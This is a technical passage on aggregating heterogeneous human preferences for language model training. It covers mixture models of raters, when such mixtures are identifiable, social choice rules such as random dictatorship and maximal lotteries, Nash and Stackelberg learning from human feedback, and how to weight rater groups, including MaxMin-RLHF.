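The usual remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. That works here because the correct solution has a higher average log-likelihood per rater (−1.05) than the faulty one (−1.49). With many types and responses, however, every run may miss the best solution.

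Other algorithms don't start from a guess in this way. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) presents one that chooses parameters to match selected frequencies in the rankings, such as how often each response comes first. In experiments with two types, it was much faster than an EM-style algorithm and had competitive accuracy.

### How many types to allow

Because extra types give a mixture more freedom to fit the data, a common solution is to penalize each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

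$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+q\log m,$$

where q is the number of free parameters and m is the number of raters. Lower values are better.

Suppose 20 raters give complete rankings in exactly the proportions 45–35–20. A single Plackett–Luce type has two free parameters, a log-likelihood of −34.9 and a BIC of 75.9. Three types have eight free parameters, a log-likelihood of −21.0 and a BIC of 65.9. Three types have the lower, and therefore better, BIC even with so few raters because the rankings are far from what a single set of scores would produce.

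A more direct test is to hide some of each rater's comparisons, estimate memberships from the rest, and check how well the model predicts the hidden choices. Extra types that only fit noise will make these predictions worse.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) infers the number of types from the data, up to a limit of five. It uses a Dirichlet process prior, which puts most of the weight on a few types unless the data support more. Under this prior, the expected number of types for m comparisons is about $\gamma\log(1+m/\gamma)$, where the analyst sets γ. For 9,800 comparisons, that is about one type if γ is 0.1 and about five if γ is 0.5. Enough informative data can outweigh the prior, but when the evidence is weak, the number of types found may depend mostly on γ.

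The number of types also depends on how the model accounts for consistent behaviour. Suppose all six rankings of three responses are equally common and nobody ever contradicts their own ranking. If the developer has complete rankings, one Plackett–Luce type with equal scores fits the data perfectly. If the developer instead has three linked comparisons from each rater and uses the Bradley–Terry mixture, one type with equal scores predicts that a quarter of raters will choose in a cycle. None do, so with enough data the developer will find several types, possibly one for each ranking. The combined distribution is one third for each response in both cases. The number of types is partly a product of the model, so it isn't a reliable count of factions.

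### Carelessness that looks like a type

A fitted type may also consist of people who weren't paying attention. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that the quality of participants can vary widely in crowdsourced evaluations. Raters who click at random look like a type with equal scores for all responses. If they made up 10% of the raters and the rest followed the 45–35–20 profile, averaging over all types would give 43.8%, 34.8% and 21.3%. The change is small here, but with many responses the careless type would spread its 10% over all of them, including some that nobody wants.

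Some models distinguish types of raters by how attentive they are. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses EM to compute the probability that each user is attentive rather than casual. The same algorithm is used to find types with different tastes, but here the developer should give less weight to casual users' answers, which would be wrong to do to a minority's answers.

Asking raters the same question twice helps to distinguish a population evenly split between two firm preferences from one in which everyone is guessing. Raters with firm preferences all repeat their first answer, while only about half of those guessing do. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* considers repeating questions in this way, as well as letting raters abstain. Raters may remember their first answer, so the developer should leave some time before repeating the question.

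### When the data determine the types

Even with unlimited data and a perfect algorithm, two different sets of types may fit equally well. A mixture model is identifiable if this never happens, except when the two sets differ only in their labels. Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce types over n responses is not identifiable when k is at least (n+1)/2, even from complete rankings. With three responses, the problem arises with as few as two types. The proof's construction gives the following pair of mixtures, among others.

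| Mixture | Size of type | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 70–30 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 80–20 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80–20 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each of the six rankings is as common in one mixture as in the other, so a developer could not tell which mixture is right from any number of complete rankings. Yet both types like a best in the 70–30 mixture, while a fifth of the population likes a least in the 80–20 mixture.

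This ambiguity does not affect the result of size-weighted aggregation. Both mixtures give 52% for a and 24% each for b and c, because these are the first-choice shares. But a developer who gave the types equal weight would get 60% for a from one mixture and 40% from the other. The ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to describe the groups or train a separate model for each.

The problem does not arise for the 45–35–20 profile, even though it has three types and only three responses. If a type sometimes swapped two neighbouring responses in one of the three rankings, it would produce a ranking that nobody holds. Each type must therefore have one fixed ranking, and the types' sizes must be 45%, 35% and 20%.

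Most theorems that guarantee recovery allow exceptions. They show that a mixture is *generically* identifiable, meaning that randomly drawn parameters are ambiguous with probability zero. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved generic identifiability for pairwise votes that are not linked by rater, which had been an open question. The table combines that paper's results for separate choices with those of Zhao and colleagues for complete rankings.

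| Data | Number of types | Number of responses, n | Can the types be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked pairwise votes | 2 | 5 or more | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Unlinked choices from three | 2 | 4 or more | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Complete rankings | 2 | 4 or more | Yes, always |
| Complete rankings | At most ⌊(n−2)/2⌋! | 6 or more | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Complete rankings | (n+1)/2 or more | Any | Not always |

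With ten responses and complete rankings, for example, up to 24 types are generically identifiable, although exceptions exist from six types upward.

The result for pairwise votes is consistent with the earlier finding that different populations can have the same pairwise table, because Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two types, each of which follows Bradley–Terry. This assumption supplies information that the votes alone don't contain. With five responses, there are nine unknowns (four relative scores for each type and one group size), and the table contains ten numbers. With four responses, there are seven unknowns and only six numbers.

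Pairwise votes can be enough to identify raters' types if the developer assumes a suitable model or links votes from the same rater. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) therefore go too far in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* when they state that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

The exceptions still matter because a polarized population may come close to one. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) implies that pairwise votes leave some two-type mixtures ambiguous, however many responses there are. One familiar case is a population split into equal halves with exactly opposite scores, where every pair ties. A real population will rarely match this case exactly, but if the split is 51–49 and the scores are still opposite, every pairwise share lies between 49% and 51%. With 2,500 comparisons of a pair, the standard error is one percentage point,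 as large as the biggest possible departure from a tie. The theorem guarantees that infinite data would reveal the mixture, but a developer with a realistic budget would learn almost nothing about it.

### What linked comparisons add

*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) gives a simple case where linking is necessary. In one population, half of the raters rank a, b, c, d and half rank b, a, d, c. In another, half rank b, a, c, d and half rank a, b, d, c. Both populations produce the same rankings of any two or three responses equally often. Linking each rater's comparison of a and b to their comparison of c and d distinguishes the populations, because everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d in the first population but d to c in the second.

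Two linked comparisons, meaning two from the same rater, can also be used to measure how much raters disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, with anonymous votes, no M-estimator (a broad class that includes most methods that minimize an average loss) can reliably estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies across raters. A dataset with linked pairs makes this possible. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) has a related result for economic models of choice. Data from several choice occasions are generically enough to determine how each type chooses and how common it is.

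Oh and Shah also worked out how many raters are enough to estimate a whole mixture. Their algorithm doesn't use EM. It measures how often answers to different questions occur together, in pairs and in triples, so each rater has to answer at least three questions. From these frequencies it separates the types, and then it fits scores to each one. The guarantee has three conditions:

- No type's pairwise results are a weighted combination of the other types' results.
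- The study includes enough different pairs, the types differ on many of them, and no type is too hard to detect.
- The pairs connect all the responses, so that a chain of comparisons leads from any response to any other.

In a well-behaved case with r types of similar size and n responses, the required number of raters grows in proportion to

$$r^{3.5}\,n^3(\log n)^4,$$

provided that r is much smaller than $n^{2/7}$. Going from two types to three multiplies the requirement by about four, and doubling the number of responses multiplies it by more than eight. The limit on r is severe, because $n^{2/7}$ is only about 3.7 for 100 responses. These are conditions under which the algorithm provably works, and it may also succeed with less data.

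A study needs more raters when each one makes only a few comparisons. In an example with two equally common types of rater, Oh and Shah find that the required number grows by a factor of roughly the number of pairs in the study divided by the number of comparisons per rater. If a study covers all 45 pairs of ten responses and each rater judges three of them, it needs on the order of 15 times as many raters as one in which everybody judges nearly every pair.

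A 2008 study by Gormley and Murphy shows why these theorems matter in practice. It fitted four Plackett–Luce types to Irish election ballots with five candidates and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues point out that four types are not identifiable with only five candidates, and that their more lenient theorem requires at least six candidates. Another set of blocs might therefore fit the ballots equally well. They don't show that such a set exists, but they argue that studies like this one should address the possibility.

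### Several orderings within one language model

Chawla and colleagues used a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to study the choices of seven open-weight language models. The language models compared pairs of items in four tasks, deciding which of two people a runaway car should hit, which joke is funnier, which US city has more inhabitants, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the language models judged every pair under four wordings and in both orders.

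If choices come from a single noisy ordering, then in any three items, the top item's margin over the bottom one should be at least as large as the margin between any other pair. The models' choices often violated this condition, as did some of the sushi triples. The models' violations remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of presentation fixed.

Their mixture draws a new component, each with its own ordering, for every comparison the model answers. Each component also chooses at random with some probability. The table gives the effective number of components, which equals the actual number if all are the same size and is lower if their sizes differ. For three components with sizes of 45%, 35% and 20%, it would be 2.85.

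| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

*The sampling algorithm did not converge properly.

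The researchers tested the method by generating data from known components and trying to recover them. They report reliable recovery for up to four components and worse results for five. But the simulations in their appendix cover one, two, three and five components, so they show reliable recovery only up to three. In the five-component example they display, the estimated scores still had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, and most of the error was in the smallest components. Recovery also failed when random choices dominated or when many components had similar scores.

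An effective number above 4 requires at least five components. The model allows at most five, and recovery gets worse at five, so the four values above 4 in the table are the least trustworthy.

The predictive evidence for a mixture is stronger than the evidence for its exact number of components. Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The paper attributes the weak gains to those fits having nearly one component, but its results show several components for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations. At least some of these extra components seem to add little to the predictions.

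Multiple orderings also don't explain all the inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B violated the single-ordering condition on the moral dilemmas, yet its fitted mixture had only one component there. Nor does a component necessarily represent a set of values. In the city task, Denver's correct rank by population is 19th, but two components of DeepSeek-R1 14B rank it third and the largest component ranks it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and a similar fit to human ratings could produce a "type" that reflects a shared misunderstanding.

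### Fitting types to people's moral judgments

Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors sparing law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives. The third has the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 31B's ordering resembled the largest component (rank correlation 0.68) and had no correlation with the third.

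This suggests that the average of the human votes hides at least two opposed views. The fit used pooled votes and drew a component for each comparison, so the percentages are shares of comparisons. The same person could have contributed to all three components, so the result doesn't show that 59% of people hold one of these views. The researchers ran their test on hidden pairs only for the language models, so it provides no evidence that three components predict human choices better than one.

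Linking each participant's answers across dilemmas would directly test whether the components correspond to groups of people. If they do, someone who spares a child over an executive in one dilemma should be more likely than average to spare a pregnant woman over a doctor in another. This pattern would be much weaker if individuals switched between the two views from one dilemma to another, and the 59% and 26% would then be unsuitable as subgroup sizes.

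## Rival rules for the same votes

A developer who knows the exact size of every subgroup still has to decide whether those sizes should determine how often the model gives each response. Other rules use the same votes to select whatever can win a majority.

Rules can give different results even with only two responses. If 60% of raters prefer the first, a proportional rule returns it 60% of the time, and majority rule returns it every time. Fishburn and Gehrlein (1977) analysed all the two-candidate rules that treat voters alike, treat candidates alike and never lower a candidate's chances when it gains votes. With n voters, each of these rules is a mixture of about n/2 basic ones, which range from a coin toss to simple majority.

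Majority rule satisfies the most raters on average, 60% in this case, but the smaller group never gets its preferred response. Under the proportional rule, the larger group gets its preferred response 60% of the time and the smaller group 40% of the time, which lowers the average to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

### Drawing one rater at random

With more than two responses, the natural proportional rule is random dictatorship, which gives each response a probability equal to its share of first choices. Its best-known advantage is that raters have no reason to lie. A rater's report matters only if the rule draws that rater, and the rule then returns the response they named as their favourite, so naming anything other than their true favourite can only make the outcome worse for them.

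A rule is strategy-proof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the other raters report. For random outcomes, the philosopher Allan Gibbard defined "better" as a higher expected benefit, which is the average of the responses' benefits to the rater, weighted by their probabilities. He required honesty to be best for every set of benefits that fits the rater's ranking, whether the rater likes their second choice almost as much as their first or barely more than their last.

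Rules without randomness can't achieve this if three or more responses can win, unless one fixed rater always decides. Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers rules that use chance. As Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, states it, random dictatorship is the only rule that meets three conditions when raters have strict rankings:

- It is strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense.
- It treats all raters alike.
- It gives zero probability to any response that everyone likes less than some other response.

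The theorem needs at least three responses, because majority rule also meets all three conditions when there are only two.

Without the second condition, a rule that draws some raters more often than others also qualifies. Without the third, a developer could draw two responses at random, ask a random rater to choose between them, and return the winner. Raters have no reason to lie under this rule either, and the pairwise table is enough to calculate the result, because each response's probability is proportional to its Borda score. In the 45–35–20 profile, the rule gives 36.7% for a, 38.3% for b and 25.0% for c. With n responses, it gives each one a probability of at least 2/n times its first-choice share, which is the best guarantee possible on every profile for a rule based on the table. But it can return a response that every rater ranks below another. If everyone ranks a first, b second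 and c third, it returns b a third of the time.

The original definition of group preference matching can depart from first-choice shares when raters with different rankings belong to the same subgroup. Suppose a developer chooses the partition by a fixed method that treats all raters alike. Gibbard's theorem implies that if the result differs from the first-choice shares on any profile, then either some rater can sometimes gain by lying or the model will sometimes give a response that everyone likes less than another.

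### Averaging probabilities

A rater with no firm favourite might choose a 70% of the time and b 30% of the time. In 1973 the economist Michael Intriligator proposed the average rule for such cases, in which the collective probability of each option is the mean of the individual probabilities. *Social preference ordering in a probabilistic voting model* (1975) applies this rule and then draws an option at random from the resulting distribution. A model that follows group preference matching does the same with subgroups in place of individuals.

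Intriligator derived the rule from three conditions. The result must always be a distribution, a response to which everyone assigns zero must get zero, and when one rater's probability for a response rises, its collective probability must rise at a fixed rate that is the same for every rater. The third condition makes the collective probability of response i equal to a constant $c_i$ times the sum of the raters' probabilities, plus another constant. The second condition makes the added constant zero. If all m raters assign 100% to i, every other response gets zero, so i must get 100% and $c_i$ must be 1/m. The argument is valid but not very persuasive, since requiring a fixed rate already assumes most of the answer.

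Statisticians call a weighted average of several people's probabilities a linear opinion pool. In *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) assume that when two separate groups merge, the new result is always a mixture of their previous results, with some weight on each. They prove that the rule must then be a weighted average of the members' own results, and that each member's weight doesn't depend on who else is in the group.

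The proof requires that the possible results don't all lie on one line. Three raters with different favourites guarantee this, but with only two responses the theorem can fail. If the rule also treats all raters and all responses alike, the weights must be equal. When each rater has one firm favourite, the rule must then give each response a probability equal to its share of first choices.

This theorem also explains why the partition matters under the original definition. When two raters with opposite rankings of three responses share a subgroup, the middle response gets a third of the probability, but it gets none in any mixture of the distributions computed for each rater separately. Preference matching distributions therefore violate the merging condition, and averaging them by subgroup size gives a result that still depends on the partition.

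Multiplying the raters' probabilities instead of adding them would give each rater a veto, because a single zero makes the product zero. In the 45–35–20 profile, every response would get a zero from the groups that don't rank it first, so all the products would be zero.

The average rule no longer protects against lying if raters care about the mix of responses itself. Suppose three raters want the model to give a short answer 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. The average is 60%. If the first rater claims to want no short answers at all, the average falls to 50%, which is closer to the 30% they really want. Gibbard's result does not apply here because it covers raters who report rankings and judge a distribution by the responses it may produce.

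### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery extends majority rule to sets of votes without a Condorcet winner. It is defined by a game in which two players each choose a distribution over responses. Each player draws one response from their distribution, and a randomly chosen rater picks the response they prefer. A maximal lottery is a distribution that wins at least as often as it loses against every other distribution.

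Let $M_{ij}=P(i\succ j)-P(j\succ i)$ be the margin of i over j. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij}\ge 0\quad\text{for every response } j.$$

Checking single responses is enough, because every rival distribution is a mixture of them. The game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 100%.

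In the 45–35–20 profile, a leads b by 0.30, b leads c by 0.60, and c leads a by 0.10. To break even against each response, the probabilities must satisfy

$$0.10\,p_c=0.30\,p_b,\qquad 0.30\,p_a=0.60\,p_c,\qquad 0.60\,p_b=0.10\,p_a.$$

So c must have three times the probability of b, and a must have twice the probability of c. The maximal lottery gives 60% to a, 10% to b and 30% to c, compared with first-choice shares of 45%, 35% and 20%.

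In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Because c beats a only narrowly, b gets just 10%, even though 35% of raters rank it first. The lottery also violates the merging condition. The raters who rank a, b, c would get a on their own, and the other 55% would get b, their Condorcet winner. When the two groups merge, c gets 30%, although neither group would get it alone.

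Raters can exploit this. Suppose some of those who rank b, c, a, making up 5% of the population, report c, b, a instead. This reduces b's lead over c from 0.60 to 0.50 and leaves the other margins unchanged. The lottery becomes 55.6% for a, 11.1% for b and 33.3% for c. These raters ranked their favourite, b, lower, yet its probability rises, as does that of their second choice, c. Reversing the change shows that moving b up in some rankings can make it less likely, so the rule violates monotonicity.

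The main argument for maximal lotteries is a uniqueness theorem. According to Brandt, no other rule that treats raters alike meets these three conditions for strict rankings, apart from some mild technical assumptions:

- If two separate populations get the same distribution, their union also gets it.
- Adding variants of one response doesn't change the probabilities of the others.
- A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 100%.

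Random dictatorship meets the first two conditions. Someone who accepts those two can therefore reject maximal lotteries only by rejecting the third, as supporters of proportional rules do.

A second theorem replaces the last two conditions with the single requirement that variants split their total probability in the same proportions as if they were the only responses. Random dictatorship fails this requirement. Suppose the responses are a short answer and two versions of a long one. Half of the raters want a long answer, and they all prefer the first version. The other half want the short answer, but prefer the second long version to the first. The first version then gets 50% and the second gets nothing, although the two would tie if they were the only responses.

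The protection against variants covers only exact duplicates, a limit that matters for language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that near-duplicates can change a maximal lottery however similar they are. Suppose a beats b with 50.1% of the vote and gets all the probability. The developer then adds a near-copy of a that beats a with 50.1% but loses to b with 49.9%. The three responses now form a cycle with equal margins, so each gets a third of the probability, including b, which previously had none.

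### Nash learning from human feedback

Because a developer can't list every possible response to a prompt and solve equations for them, Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to play the game against versions of itself, using a preference model that predicts which of two responses raters would prefer. The training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Halpern and colleagues explain that this equilibrium is exactly the maximal lottery when the list of responses to one prompt is fixed and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers usually add such a penalty, which shifts the equilibrium.

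Halpern and colleagues also compare rules by average benefit. They assume that every response has a benefit between 0 and 1 for each rater, and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with scores equal to η times the benefit, so a larger η means more consistent choices. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average benefit to the average benefit the rule achieves. For large η, the distortion of a maximal lottery is at most about η/2, and no rule that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee less. Always returning the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score has a distortion of at least about η and possibly as much as a multiple of η².

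This is a good reason to prefer Nash learning to standard reward maximization if the developer is aiming for average benefit and has only anonymous votes. It is a weaker reason to reject first-choice shares, which require richer data and serve a different aim.

### A Leader and a Follower

Nash learning can produce random answers where users need consistent ones. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) avoids this by having the players move in turn. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to give one that raters prefer. The Leader therefore does best with the response whose worst pairwise result is highest. In the 45–35–20 profile, the Leader chooses *a* and the Follower replies with *c*. Kim and colleagues' rule also approaches *a* as β grows.

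If a user keeps asking for another answer, the Follower can reply to its own last response. After a and c it gives b, so three answers always include the user's favourite. In the paper's example with equal thirds, two answers include it 67% of the time. Independent draws from the maximal lottery include it 56% of the time in two answers and 70% in three. But drawing at random without repeating a response would do as well as the Follower, so the advantage in this example comes from avoiding repetition.

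The experiments give better evidence for the Follower than for the Leader. Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to play both roles. A preference model fitted to 11,826 annotated dialogues judged the answers. The Leader's answers roughly tied with those of a Nash-trained model, winning 50.3% of the time. The Follower's revisions won 59.4% of the time against the Nash-trained model and 60.5% against the Leader. The Nash-trained model gained nothing when asked to improve its own answers (49.3%), which suggests that training for revision matters.

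The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers, the Follower scored 44.6% and the Leader 35.0% after a correction for length. But on a test of how well models follow verifiable instructions, the Follower scored 61.9% and the Leader 71.7%. None of these tests measured whether people with different tastes got answers they liked, so they don't show that a Leader and a Follower serve a divided population better than a proportional rule would.

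### A compromise that few people rank first

Size-weighted averaging looks worst when most people find a response acceptable but few rank it first. Consider this profile:

- 45% of raters rank a, c, b
- 45% rank b, c, a
- 10% rank c, a, b

Response c wins 55% of the vote against a and 55% against b, so it is the Condorcet winner, and a maximal lottery gives it a probability of 100%. Sampling by first-choice shares gives c 10% and a and b 45% each. Every rater then receives their last choice 45% of the time, which never happens under the maximal lottery.

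Under the original definition of group preference matching, a developer could also put the two large groups, whose rankings are opposite, in one subgroup, which would give 30% to a, 30% to b and 40% to c. Kim and colleagues' rule gives c 38%.

Whether c deserves more than 10% depends on how good a second choice is. Suppose a rater gets a benefit of 1 from their first choice, v from their second and 0 from their last. Always giving c produces an average benefit of 0.1 + 0.9v, and giving each response in proportion to its first-choice votes produces 0.415 + 0.135v. Always giving c is better on average if v is above about 0.41.

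When raters disagree about how much detail an explanation should have, a medium answer may be nearly as good as a rater's favourite. But if a is a meat recipe, b is a vegetarian one and c contains a little meat, vegetarians may rank c above a and still have no use for either. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a maximal lottery gives the same result for both, and so do the first-choice shares. To tell the cases apart, a developer could ask raters whether they would rather have c every time or an even chance of a or b. Those in the two large groups should prefer c if its benefit to them is above 0.5.

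The objection gets stronger as the number of groups grows. Suppose three equal groups have different favourites but all rank d second. Random dictatorship never returns d, although each rater would prefer d to the drawn response two times out of three. With ten such groups, each rater would prefer d nine times out of ten. Maximal lotteries pass a strict efficiency test that rules out this kind of result, but random dictatorship fails it, as Brandt notes. The groups could solve the problem by agreeing to name d as their first choice. Gibbard's theorem doesn't exclude this, since it covers only raters who act alone.

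### When a small majority takes everything

The majority rules have an equally awkward case in near-ties. Suppose 50.1% of raters prefer the first of two responses. A maximal lottery gives that response every time, and so does standard reward maximization without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If 0.2% of raters switch to preferring the second, both rules give the second response every time, while the proportional rule only lowers the first response's probability from 50.1% to 49.9%. Kim and colleagues use a near-tie like this to argue that majority rules neglect large minorities and react too strongly to small changes in the data.

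The compromise example is just as sensitive. If 6% of the population switch from b, c, a to b, a, c, then 51% prefer a to c. Response a becomes the Condorcet winner, and all the probability moves from c to a, even though the first-choice shares stay the same. A maximal lottery can also give all the probability to a response that hardly anyone ranks first. If the three groups make up 49.9%, 49.9% and 0.2% of the population, c still wins both of its comparisons and gets 100%.

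These cases would not be rare in practice, because a maximal lottery uses chance only when there is no Condorcet winner or when there are ties. Zhu and colleagues' panels of designers produced no cycle on the large majority of prompts, and on those prompts a maximal lottery for the panel would always return the same image.

The disadvantage to a minority also accumulates over many prompts. If the same 40% of raters disagree with the majority every time, majority rule never gives them the response they prefer, while a proportional rule does so 40% of the time. Halpern and colleagues add that sampling from a mixture of models trained for different groups keeps answers varied over repeated use, which they consider particularly valuable for creative work.

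Brandt describes the opposite risk, that a proportional lottery selects something most people oppose. He notes that this problem disappears if the probabilities represent shares of something divisible, such as time or a budget. A language model's answers are divided this way across many users, but a user who asks once gets a single answer, which may be their last choice. Proportional rules therefore seem better suited to matters of taste, where people can ask again, than to questions where one unwanted answer does serious harm.

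### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules for n responses, assuming strict rankings and no penalty for moving away from a starting model. A rule is marked "yes" for Pareto efficiency if it gives a response zero probability whenever everyone prefers the same alternative to it.

| Rule | Condorcet winner gets 100% | Share for each first choice | Pareto efficient | Exact duplicates leave other responses unchanged | Strategy-proof | Pairwise table is enough |
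|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice shares (random dictatorship) | No | In full | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random pair, random rater | No | At least 2/n of it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues' rule at β = 0 | No | At least 2/n of it | Yes | No | No, but gains have a limit | Yes |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stackelberg Leader | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes | No | No | Yes |

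The Leader fails on duplicates because variants of a winning response can defeat one another. If three versions of c form a cycle in which each loses to another by two to one, each version's worst result falls to 33%. In the compromise example, the Leader would then switch from c to a or b, whose worst results are 45%.

No rule that treats all raters alike can be Pareto efficient and also have "yes" in the last two columns. By Gibbard's theorem, only random dictatorship is both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient when there are at least three responses, and it needs the first-choice shares, which the pairwise table doesn't determine. A developer who collects only anonymous pairwise votes must therefore accept either that some raters can gain by lying or that the model will sometimes give one answer when every rater prefers another.

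## Which weight each group should get

Group preference matching weights each subgroup by its share of the raters. This weighting is right only if the raters resemble the people the model will serve and a group's influence on the output should depend only on its size.

### Raters and users

Developers rarely recruit raters as a random sample of their users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimizes an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. Weighting each group by its share of the raters has the same problem, because those shares depend on who was recruited.

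A group might make up 10% of raters but 30% of users. Suppose its members want a short answer 90% of the time, and everyone else wants one 20% of the time. Weighting the groups by their share of raters gives a short answer a probability of 27% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2), while weighting them by their share of users gives 41% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2).

A developer can make the same correction by weighting individual raters. Each rater's weight is their group's share of users divided by its share of raters, so a member of the small group counts as 3 raters and anyone else as about 0.78. This makes the result less precise, because if there are 1,000 raters, only 100 of them now supply 30% of the result. For a response that half of each group ranks first, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 raters in the right proportions. About 700 raters in the right proportions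 would give the same precision as the weighted 1,000.

The correction also assumes that each group's raters are like its users, and it can't help a group with no raters. Developers may know how many users live in each country, but not how many share a taste that a mixture model has found. They can estimate how common each taste is among the raters from each country, then average those estimates, weighting each country by its share of users.

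Whoever sets the weights also has to decide whom they should represent. A group with 30% of the users may send 10% of the prompts, and some people affected by the answers never use the model. This decision can also change the result of a majority rule. In the 45–35–20 profile, if the raters who rank a over b over c represented 55% of users, weighting by users would remove the cycle and make a the Condorcet winner.

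### Counting heads and adding benefits

Even with accurate user shares, size may be the wrong weight because it ignores how much each person benefits. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer answers laid out as tables, while 30% use screen readers that handle tables badly and need plain text. Each person in the first group gains 1 unit of benefit from getting their preferred format, and each person in the second gains 5. Weighting by size favours tables by 70 to 30, but plain text produces more total benefit: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units averaged over all users, compared with 0.7 for tables.

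| Rule | Tables | Plain text | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by size | 70% | 30% | 0.94 |
| Equal weight per group | 50% | 50% | 1.10 |
| Weight by size times strength | 32% | 68% | 1.25 |
| Highest average benefit | 0% | 100% | 1.50 |

Weighting groups by size assumes that everyone has an equal claim to a share of the output, however much is at stake for them. Giving each group the same weight assumes that groups have equal claims, as in a senate where large and small states have the same number of seats. Each screen-reader user then counts 2.3 times as much as each of the other users. Equal group weights may suit a model that serves several language communities, but the choice requires a reason why those groups, and not others, deserve equal standing.

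Averaging benefits across people assumes that they can be measured in the same unit. Maximizing that average leaves no reason to mix responses, because the single response with the highest average benefit does at least as well as any mixture. A developer who wants to keep some variety could weight each group by its size times the strength of its preference, but this gives up some of the average benefit.

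In the 45–35–20 profile, weighting the groups equally gives each response a probability of one third. If every rater values a first choice at 1, a second choice at v and a last choice at 0, always giving a yields the highest average benefit when v is below 0.4, and always giving b does when v is above 0.4.

### The worst-off group

Another approach looks only at the group that the model serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take this from the egalitarian rule in social choice, which maximizes the lowest benefit that anyone receives. They choose the model π that solves

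$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;F_u(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $F_u$ is the average reward of group u and the last term penalizes moving away from the starting model. Their method first sorts raters into groups with a hard-clustering version of EM and fits a reward model to each group. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model a little further towards that group's preferences.

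The paper motivates this with what it calls an impossibility result. It compares a model trained on one shared reward with a model trained for group u alone, and claims that the shared model falls short, by group u's standards, by at least

$$C\,\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u).$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of the other groups, and C depends on the reward features and the penalty. Small and unusual groups therefore have the largest guaranteed loss. The exact bound looks too strong, because the proof sketch bounds the loss by the square of an error in the reward, which would make the factor $\varepsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$. More importantly, when groups want incompatible things, no single model can match every group's own best model, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF. The theorem shows that sharing a model causes some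 loss, but not how to divide that loss among the groups.

In a first experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. GPT-2 trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min version wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The groups' preferences conflicted little, because each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted and a review can easily be both positive and short.

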